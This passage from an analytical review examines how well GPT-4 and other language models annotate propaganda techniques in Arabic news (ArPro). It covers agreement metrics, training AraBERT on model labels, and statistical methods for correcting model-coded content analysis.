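|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.695 |
| Loaded language | – | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | 0.746 | 0.660 | – |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.889 | – | – |
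| Consequential oversimplification | 0.835 | – | – |
| Obfuscation | 0.791 | – | – |
| False dilemma | – | – | 0.872 |
| Flag waving | – | 0.705 | – |
| Name calling | – | – | 0.680 |
| Slogans | – | 0.642 | – |
| Straw man | – | – | 0.697 |

Hasanain and colleagues highlight that GPT-4 agreed well with the experts on doubt, appeal to hypocrisy and loaded language in all its roles. Only doubt is in the top five for all three roles. They find the result for doubt interesting because it contradicts Nicolas Stefanovitch and Jakub Piskorski's earlier ranking of how hard each technique is to annotate, which was based on human annotators in several languages.

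GPT-4's gamma values in the annotator role are hard to reconcile with its other scores. It reaches 0.815 on doubt, but its micro-F1 is 0.117. This is partly because doubt is rare, accounting for 227 of the 13,212 spans in the training set. The top five techniques for the annotator role together make up only 9% of the spans, and they don't include loaded language, which micro-F1 mostly depends on.

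But rarity can't be the full explanation, because macro-F1 weights every technique equally. If GPT-4 had an F1 of about 0.8 on five of the 23 techniques, its macro-F1 would be at least 0.17 even if it failed on all the others. It scored 0.102 on the same task with the test paragraphs, after its positions were corrected.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated gamma for a technique only on paragraphs where both GPT-4 and the experts had marked it. The paper doesn't say how they treated the other paragraphs. If so, gamma measures how closely the two sets of spans match in those paragraphs and ignores misses and false alarms elsewhere. Suppose the experts mark doubt once in each of 100 paragraphs and GPT-4 marks it once in each of 50, but only 10 paragraphs are marked by both. If the spans in those 10 match almost perfectly, gamma will be high, even though precision is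 0.2, recall is 0.1 and F1 is 0.13.

The top techniques for the annotator role fit this explanation. A span of doubt includes the words that cast doubt and their target, and an oversimplified causal claim is normally a clause or a whole sentence. In a paragraph of at most 77 words, two long spans for the same technique will usually overlap a lot.

The changes between roles also fit the possibility that gamma covers only the paragraphs where both sides marked the technique. Agreement on doubt falls from 0.815 to 0.802 and then to 0.695 as GPT-4 gets more help. Causal oversimplification has the highest value in the annotator role and then drops out of the top five. It would be strange for GPT-4 to get worse at these techniques when its prompt names or quotes them. But if gamma is limited in this way, more help would add paragraphs to the average, including harder ones, and could lower it.

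The numbers are therefore weak evidence about which techniques GPT-4 annotates reliably. Some are also based on very few cases, as the training set has only 60 false dilemmas and even fewer straw men.

Loaded language has the most data of any technique. Hasanain and colleagues argue that letting GPT-4 consolidate this one technique could save "tremendous time and cost". The saving would probably be smaller than one would expect from the number of spans, because the experts would still have to read the same paragraphs for the other 22 techniques. The gamma of 0.774 also comes from the consolidator role, which requires three people to mark the text first.

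### Training a small model on GPT-4's labels

Labels with mistakes can still be useful for training, especially if the mistakes are scattered enough for a model to average them out. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the large version of AraBERT four times on the 6,002 training paragraphs, once with the gold labels and once with GPT-4's labels from each of its three roles. For every token, the model outputs a separate probability for each of the 23 techniques and marks those above a threshold, so several techniques can cover the same words.

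They then tested the four models on ArPro's test set and on the test set of a 2024 competition. *ArAIEval Shared Task* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, in which six teams looked for propaganda spans in Arabic tweets and news articles. The scores are micro overlap F1.

| System | ArPro test set | ArAIEval 2024 test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 working alone | 0.117 | not reported |
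| Best competition entry (CUET_sstm) | not reported | 0.300 |
| AraBERT, labels from GPT-4 as annotator | 0.127 | 0.124 |
| AraBERT, labels from GPT-4 as selector | 0.236 | 0.257 |
| AraBERT, labels from GPT-4 as consolidator | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| AraBERT, gold labels | 0.387 | 0.406 |

On ArPro, a model trained on the labels GPT-4 produced as a consolidator scores 0.335, which is 13% lower than the same model trained on the gold labels. This is the best result for GPT-4 in the paper, because the trained model needs no human annotations as input when it works on new text. Its score is also well above the 0.218 that GPT-5 with reasoning later achieved on ArPro's spans.

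Hasanain and colleagues note that all four trained models beat GPT-4 working alone. The model trained on the labels GPT-4 produced as annotator did so by only 0.010, so it performed about as badly as GPT-4, and another training run might eliminate the difference. Those labels had an F1 of only 0.117, or less if the researchers trained on the unrepaired positions.

The researchers also used gold labels, in addition to GPT-4's. They chose each model's number of training rounds and threshold by testing it on the development set, which has 672 gold-labelled paragraphs. A project without expert labels would have to set these values some other way, and the best threshold ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 across the models.

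AraBERT's score of 0.387 is much higher than the 0.249 it got in the later *ProBel* comparison, and not far below the 0.421 of the fine-tuned Qwen model, which is many times larger. The model size, output format and tuned threshold may all have helped. AraBERT's score on this task depends a lot on how researchers set it up.

On the competition data, the model trained on the consolidator's labels beat the best entry by 11%, and the one trained on gold labels beat it by 35%. The paper presents this as a test on unseen data. The texts were new to the models, but the labels follow the same 23-technique taxonomy, and Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam helped organise the competition. The companion paper doesn't specify whether the news paragraphs come from the same sites or articles as ArPro's.

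The scores suggest that the two datasets are similar. Models usually do worse on data from a different source than their training data, but the model trained on ArPro's gold labels scored higher on the competition's test set than on ArPro's own, and the one trained on the consolidator's labels scored the same on both. The competition set may just be easier, though. Either way, we can learn little from these results about how the models would do on Arabic text that another group collected and labelled.

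The training test also doesn't include a model trained on all of the general annotators' pooled spans. Those spans require exactly as much human work as the consolidator's labels, because GPT-4 needed them to produce those labels. If AraBERT scored as well when trained on them, the 0.335 would be due to the three people who marked each paragraph.

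## What the results mean for coding texts with language models

Social scientists often study news through content analysis, in which they assign texts to categories, or "code" them, and then count and compare the results. For example, researchers might code a year of articles for propaganda to find out whether state-owned papers use more of it than private ones. A language model could replace the people who do the coding, suggest codes for people to review, or explain codes people have already chosen.

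Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam's boldest claim is that GPT-4 could replace the expert consolidators for loaded language. Three people would still have to mark each paragraph, so this doesn't support coding without people. In the companion paper, people's annotations helped GPT-4, whereas most projects would want GPT-4 to help people. The evidence on explanations comes from *PropXplain*, where a model had to justify labels that people had set.

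All of this work scores individual labels or explanations. A content analysis also needs accurate totals, and a model with decent scores can still get those wrong.

### How coding errors can create a difference between outlets

In a hypothetical case, two outlets, A and B, each publish 1,000 paragraphs, of which 40% are propagandistic. A model catches 80% of these in both outlets. It also wrongly flags 10% of the neutral paragraphs in A and 30% in B, perhaps because B covers more wars and the model mistakes literal uses of words such as "massacre" for loaded language.

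| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Propagandistic paragraphs | 400 | 400 |
| Propagandistic paragraphs that the model flags | 320 | 320 |
| Neutral paragraphs that the model flags | 60 | 180 |
| Measured share of propaganda | 38% | 50% |
| True share | 40% | 40% |

The model's labels produce a gap of 12 percentage points that doesn't exist. Coding more paragraphs wouldn't help. With a million from each outlet, the measured shares would still be 38% and 50%, and the false difference would look even more certain. Overall accuracy wouldn't give much warning either, since the model is right about 80% of the 2,000 paragraphs.

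Errors that differ between groups also occur without language models. In *God says we are right!*, Fawzi, Ross and Magdy (2026) studied how state-sponsored accounts on Arabic Twitter use religious texts, without using any model labels. They started with about 124 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to five Middle Eastern states, so Twitter's attribution determined what counted as propaganda. Software then matched the tweets against the Quran and collections of hadith, the recorded words and actions of the prophet Muhammad.

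To validate the matching, they read 100 tweets matched to Quran verses and 100 matched to hadith, and found that 95 of the first group and all of the second were correct. One author hand-coded the 3,973 tweets that also had political keywords, and another coded a random 5% of them. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.91. The three codes, support for one's own side, attack on opponents, and non-political, were much simpler than ArPro's.

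77% of the possible hadith tweets from Iranian accounts matched nothing in the reference collections, compared with 9% from Egyptian accounts. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this to the collections, which come from the Sunni branch of Islam, while Iran follows the Shia branch. A check of 100 matched tweets can't reveal such a gap, because it leaves out the tweets the software failed to match.

### Correcting the totals with a hand-coded sample

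Researchers can correct for this by having people code a random sample from each outlet and measuring how far the model is off. In a sample of 200 paragraphs from outlet A, the model would on average miss 16 propagandistic paragraphs and wrongly flag 12 neutral ones. That is an undercount of 4, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected share is 38 + 2 = 40%. In outlet B it would miss 16 and wrongly flag 36. That is an overcount of 20, or 10 points, so the corrected share is 50 − 10 = 40%. Results from real samples would vary around these values.

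The researchers have to correct each outlet's share separately. If they pooled the two samples, they would find an average overcount of 4 points and adjust the shares to 34% and 46%, which would leave the false gap unchanged. The samples also have to come from the texts under study rather than from ArPro's test set, where the model's error rates may be different.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning. Each text starts with the model's label. If people have also coded the text, the method adds the difference between the human label and the model's, divided by the probability that the text was sampled for human coding. If people code 200 of 10,000 texts, that probability is 0.02, so each difference is multiplied by 50 to account for errors in the texts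 they didn't code. The researchers then run the regression on these adjusted values.

In tests on 18 social science tasks, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Egami and colleagues warn that it depends on accurate human labels, which they say may not be feasible to get in some settings. It corrects only the overall estimate, so it doesn't identify which paragraphs the model got wrong.

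The correction also does not always make the estimate more precise. In outlet B, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 6.9 points, compared with 6.8 if the researchers ignored the model and used only the 200 human labels. The model makes so many mistakes there that using its labels in a simple correction does not improve precision. In outlet A, where the model is more accurate, the correction narrows the margin to 5.2 points.

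### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of problem occurs in practice. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published social science datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses like the outlet example, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each once with human labels and again with each model's labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

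GPT-4o was the best model. When the human labels showed no significant difference between the groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Averaged across the two kinds of hypothesis, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

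High accuracy didn't rule out wrong conclusions. On one task, the risk was 16% despite a weighted F1 of 0.96. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and framing. None of the tasks involved propaganda techniques, but the last three seem closer to propaganda than humour does.

The "hacking" in the title refers to researchers' freedom to choose a model and a prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the tested combinations produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the one that gives a significant result can therefore find support for almost any hypothesis, even without meaning to cheat. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

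A barely significant result can flip after a few label changes, and the risk was highest, around 70%, for such borderline cases. Labels from a second team of human coders would presumably flip some of them too. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

The study also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30–38%. With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate was about 10%. A related correction method, confidence-driven inference, brought the rate down to the intended 5%. It has people check more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling.

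The corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. On average, 1,000 human labels alone had an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any approach that used a model. This fits the example of outlet B, where a mediocre model added nothing to 200 human labels. Hand-coding a random sample may be enough for a project that compares only a few outlets.

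### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

Projects that need a label for every text, for instance to train a small model, need to know whether the language model's labels are as good as a person's. The language model's F1 score against gold labels is not enough to show this, because a person would not score 1 either.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares a model directly with human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. In experiments with six models, at least one model passed on eight of ten datasets with a plain prompt, and on a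 ninth when the prompt included solved examples.

ArPro doesn't fit this design well, because three of its seven general annotators read each paragraph, and the three varied. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It draws a random set of texts with three human labels each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then swaps one label per text for the model's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times, and the model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the swap lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). For ArPro's yes-or-no labels, where alpha was about 0.30, the limit would be a drop of 0.07, to about 0.23.

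They tried 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Results depended most on the task. Every text model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on Persuasion, a dataset that appears to concern how persuasive a text is. Human agreement on Persuasion was 0.31, almost the same as in ArPro, and swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.06. This is only one dataset, and some models passed on others with similar human agreement.

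Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that guessed at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement among ArPro's general annotators is just above that limit, at 0.24 for techniques and 0.30 for any propaganda. About 100 texts are often enough, but more are needed when a task has two possible labels or few annotators per text. ArPro's yes-or-no task has both. The test would also require ArPro's individual annotations, not just the gold labels.

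Passing the test would justify using the model as one more coder, but it wouldn't necessarily justify trusting a comparison between outlets based on the model's labels. The test pools all the texts, so a model could pass even if most of its mistakes were on one outlet. Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed the 2025 version could still lead to wrong conclusions.

### Model error or legitimate disagreement

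Models arguably shouldn't be judged so strictly. If a model marks "regime" as loaded language and ArPro's experts didn't, another pair of experts might have marked it too. Human coders can also be biased, and their errors may differ between outlets, as a model's do.

The study of wrong conclusions doesn't fully answer this objection. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the labels on the rest as correct. They found no link between human agreement and the risk of wrong conclusions. But after this filtering, most of the tasks with a known alpha had perfect agreement, so this result is weak evidence about a task as contested as propaganda.

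Several observations would help to separate the two:

- If the model departs from the gold labels mainly where the three general annotators were split, the disagreement may be legitimate. If it does so equally often where all three agreed, it is probably making mistakes.
- Experts could review the disputed labels without knowing which came from a person and which from the model. If they accept the model's about as often, the gold labels are at fault as much as the model is.
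- A coder with a different but defensible reading should apply it consistently. If the model's labels change when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, they don't reflect a stable reading.
- Some mistakes are not open to interpretation, such as quoting words that aren't in the paragraph.

GPT-4's results suggest that it made many real errors. It agreed with the gold labels on techniques far less than even the lowest-scoring general annotator did, although the comparison favored the annotators because the experts worked from the annotators' spans. GPT-4 also gave wrong character positions, which were clearly mistakes.

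A model's labels may also match those of some groups of people but not others. Omar and colleagues tested this on a dataset of chatbot replies labelled for safety, which records the annotators' age, education, gender and ethnicity. Four models passed when the test pooled all annotators, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latino annotators. A similar check for propaganda would compare coders with different political views or from different Arab countries, though it wouldn't catch errors that the model shares with all the coders.

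### Models that suggest and people who review

Since 2024, some researchers have moved from replacing coders with language models to using the models to assist them. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) first had three people read 355 English tweets containing Russian propaganda and choose each tweet's main technique from a list of 14. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.12, and each tweet took 152 seconds on average. In a second round, the open model Llama 3.3 70B marked and labelled the spans in advance, and the annotators saw these suggestions when they chose the main technique. Alpha rose to 0.59, and the average time fell to 41 seconds.

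However, the two rounds differed in other ways. The second used different tweets, which the researchers picked to balance the techniques the model had predicted. They also replaced the most experienced annotator with a new one, and the other two had already practised. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the time saved, and that annotators may rely too much on the model.

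Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels got better, either. Three people who see the same suggestion tend to agree with each other even if it is wrong. The researchers hid the model's choice of main technique to keep the annotators independent. But in tweets with at least three marked spans, that choice matched the first span's label 77% of the time, so annotators could often have reached the same answer by copying that label.

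An experiment with a control group had less favourable results. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people on two subjective tasks, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. Models also scored higher when the researchers used these labels to evaluate them.

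That last result matters for any future version of ArPro, because if annotators build the gold labels from a model's suggestions, the test will partly measure how closely the tested models agree with the one that made the suggestions. Likewise, the correction of outlet totals works only if people code the random sample without seeing the model's labels. The crowdworkers in this experiment may have behaved differently from trained annotators, so a project that wants to use suggestions should have some of its own coders work without them and compare the results.

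### Explaining labels that people have set

In *PropXplain*, Hasanain and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, to write explanations for ArPro's paragraphs and for other Arabic and English texts. They gave o1 the human label and asked it to explain in under 100 words why the paragraph as a whole was or wasn't propagandistic. Three people rated each explanation in the test sets from 1 to 5.

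| Quality | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.26 | 4.71 |
| Faithfulness | 4.35 | 4.72 |
| Plausibility | 4.42 | 4.71 |
| Clarity | 4.49 | 4.76 |

The ratings of o1's explanations are good, and explaining a label suits a language model better than finding spans does. But o1 was given the correct label, so the ratings don't show that it can recognise propaganda. It might have explained the opposite label just as fluently. A stricter test would have o1 explain the opposite label for some paragraphs and check whether the raters noticed.

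Hasanain and colleagues conclude that the explanations can serve as a gold standard. They also trained a small Llama model to give a label and an explanation together. Its macro-F1 on the Arabic yes-or-no task was 0.760, while a version that gave only the label scored 0.780. An explanation could help a reviewer check a label, if the reviewer remembers that a wrong label can come with a convincing explanation.

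### The authors' advice on use

*ProBel*, a later paper by Kmainasi and colleagues, including Alam, is more cautious than the claim about loaded language. It recommends using such models to support trained human reviewers, particularly for high-stakes decisions about moderation and policy. It warns that people could use the models to suppress legitimate criticism, satire or political expression. It also asks users to report results separately for each language and task, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them.

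Criticism and satire risk being labelled propaganda because an angry column about corruption or a satirical sketch can easily contain loaded language. This is by far the most common technique in ArPro, and in the Arabic part of *ProBel*, the three most common techniques cover 95% of the propagandistic texts. A researcher who reports that 60% of an outlet's paragraphs are "propagandistic" may mostly be measuring how emotional its wording is, even if every label is correct.

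*Combating Misinformation in the Arab World* (Abouzied, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes the Arab region as particularly vulnerable to false and misleading content because of its political instability, linguistic diversity and cultural nuances. This vulnerability strengthens the case for tools that work in Arabic, but linguistic diversity makes them harder to validate. A model that codes news articles well may do worse on posts in Moroccan or Iraqi dialect, so researchers need a new hand-coded sample when they move from news to these posts.
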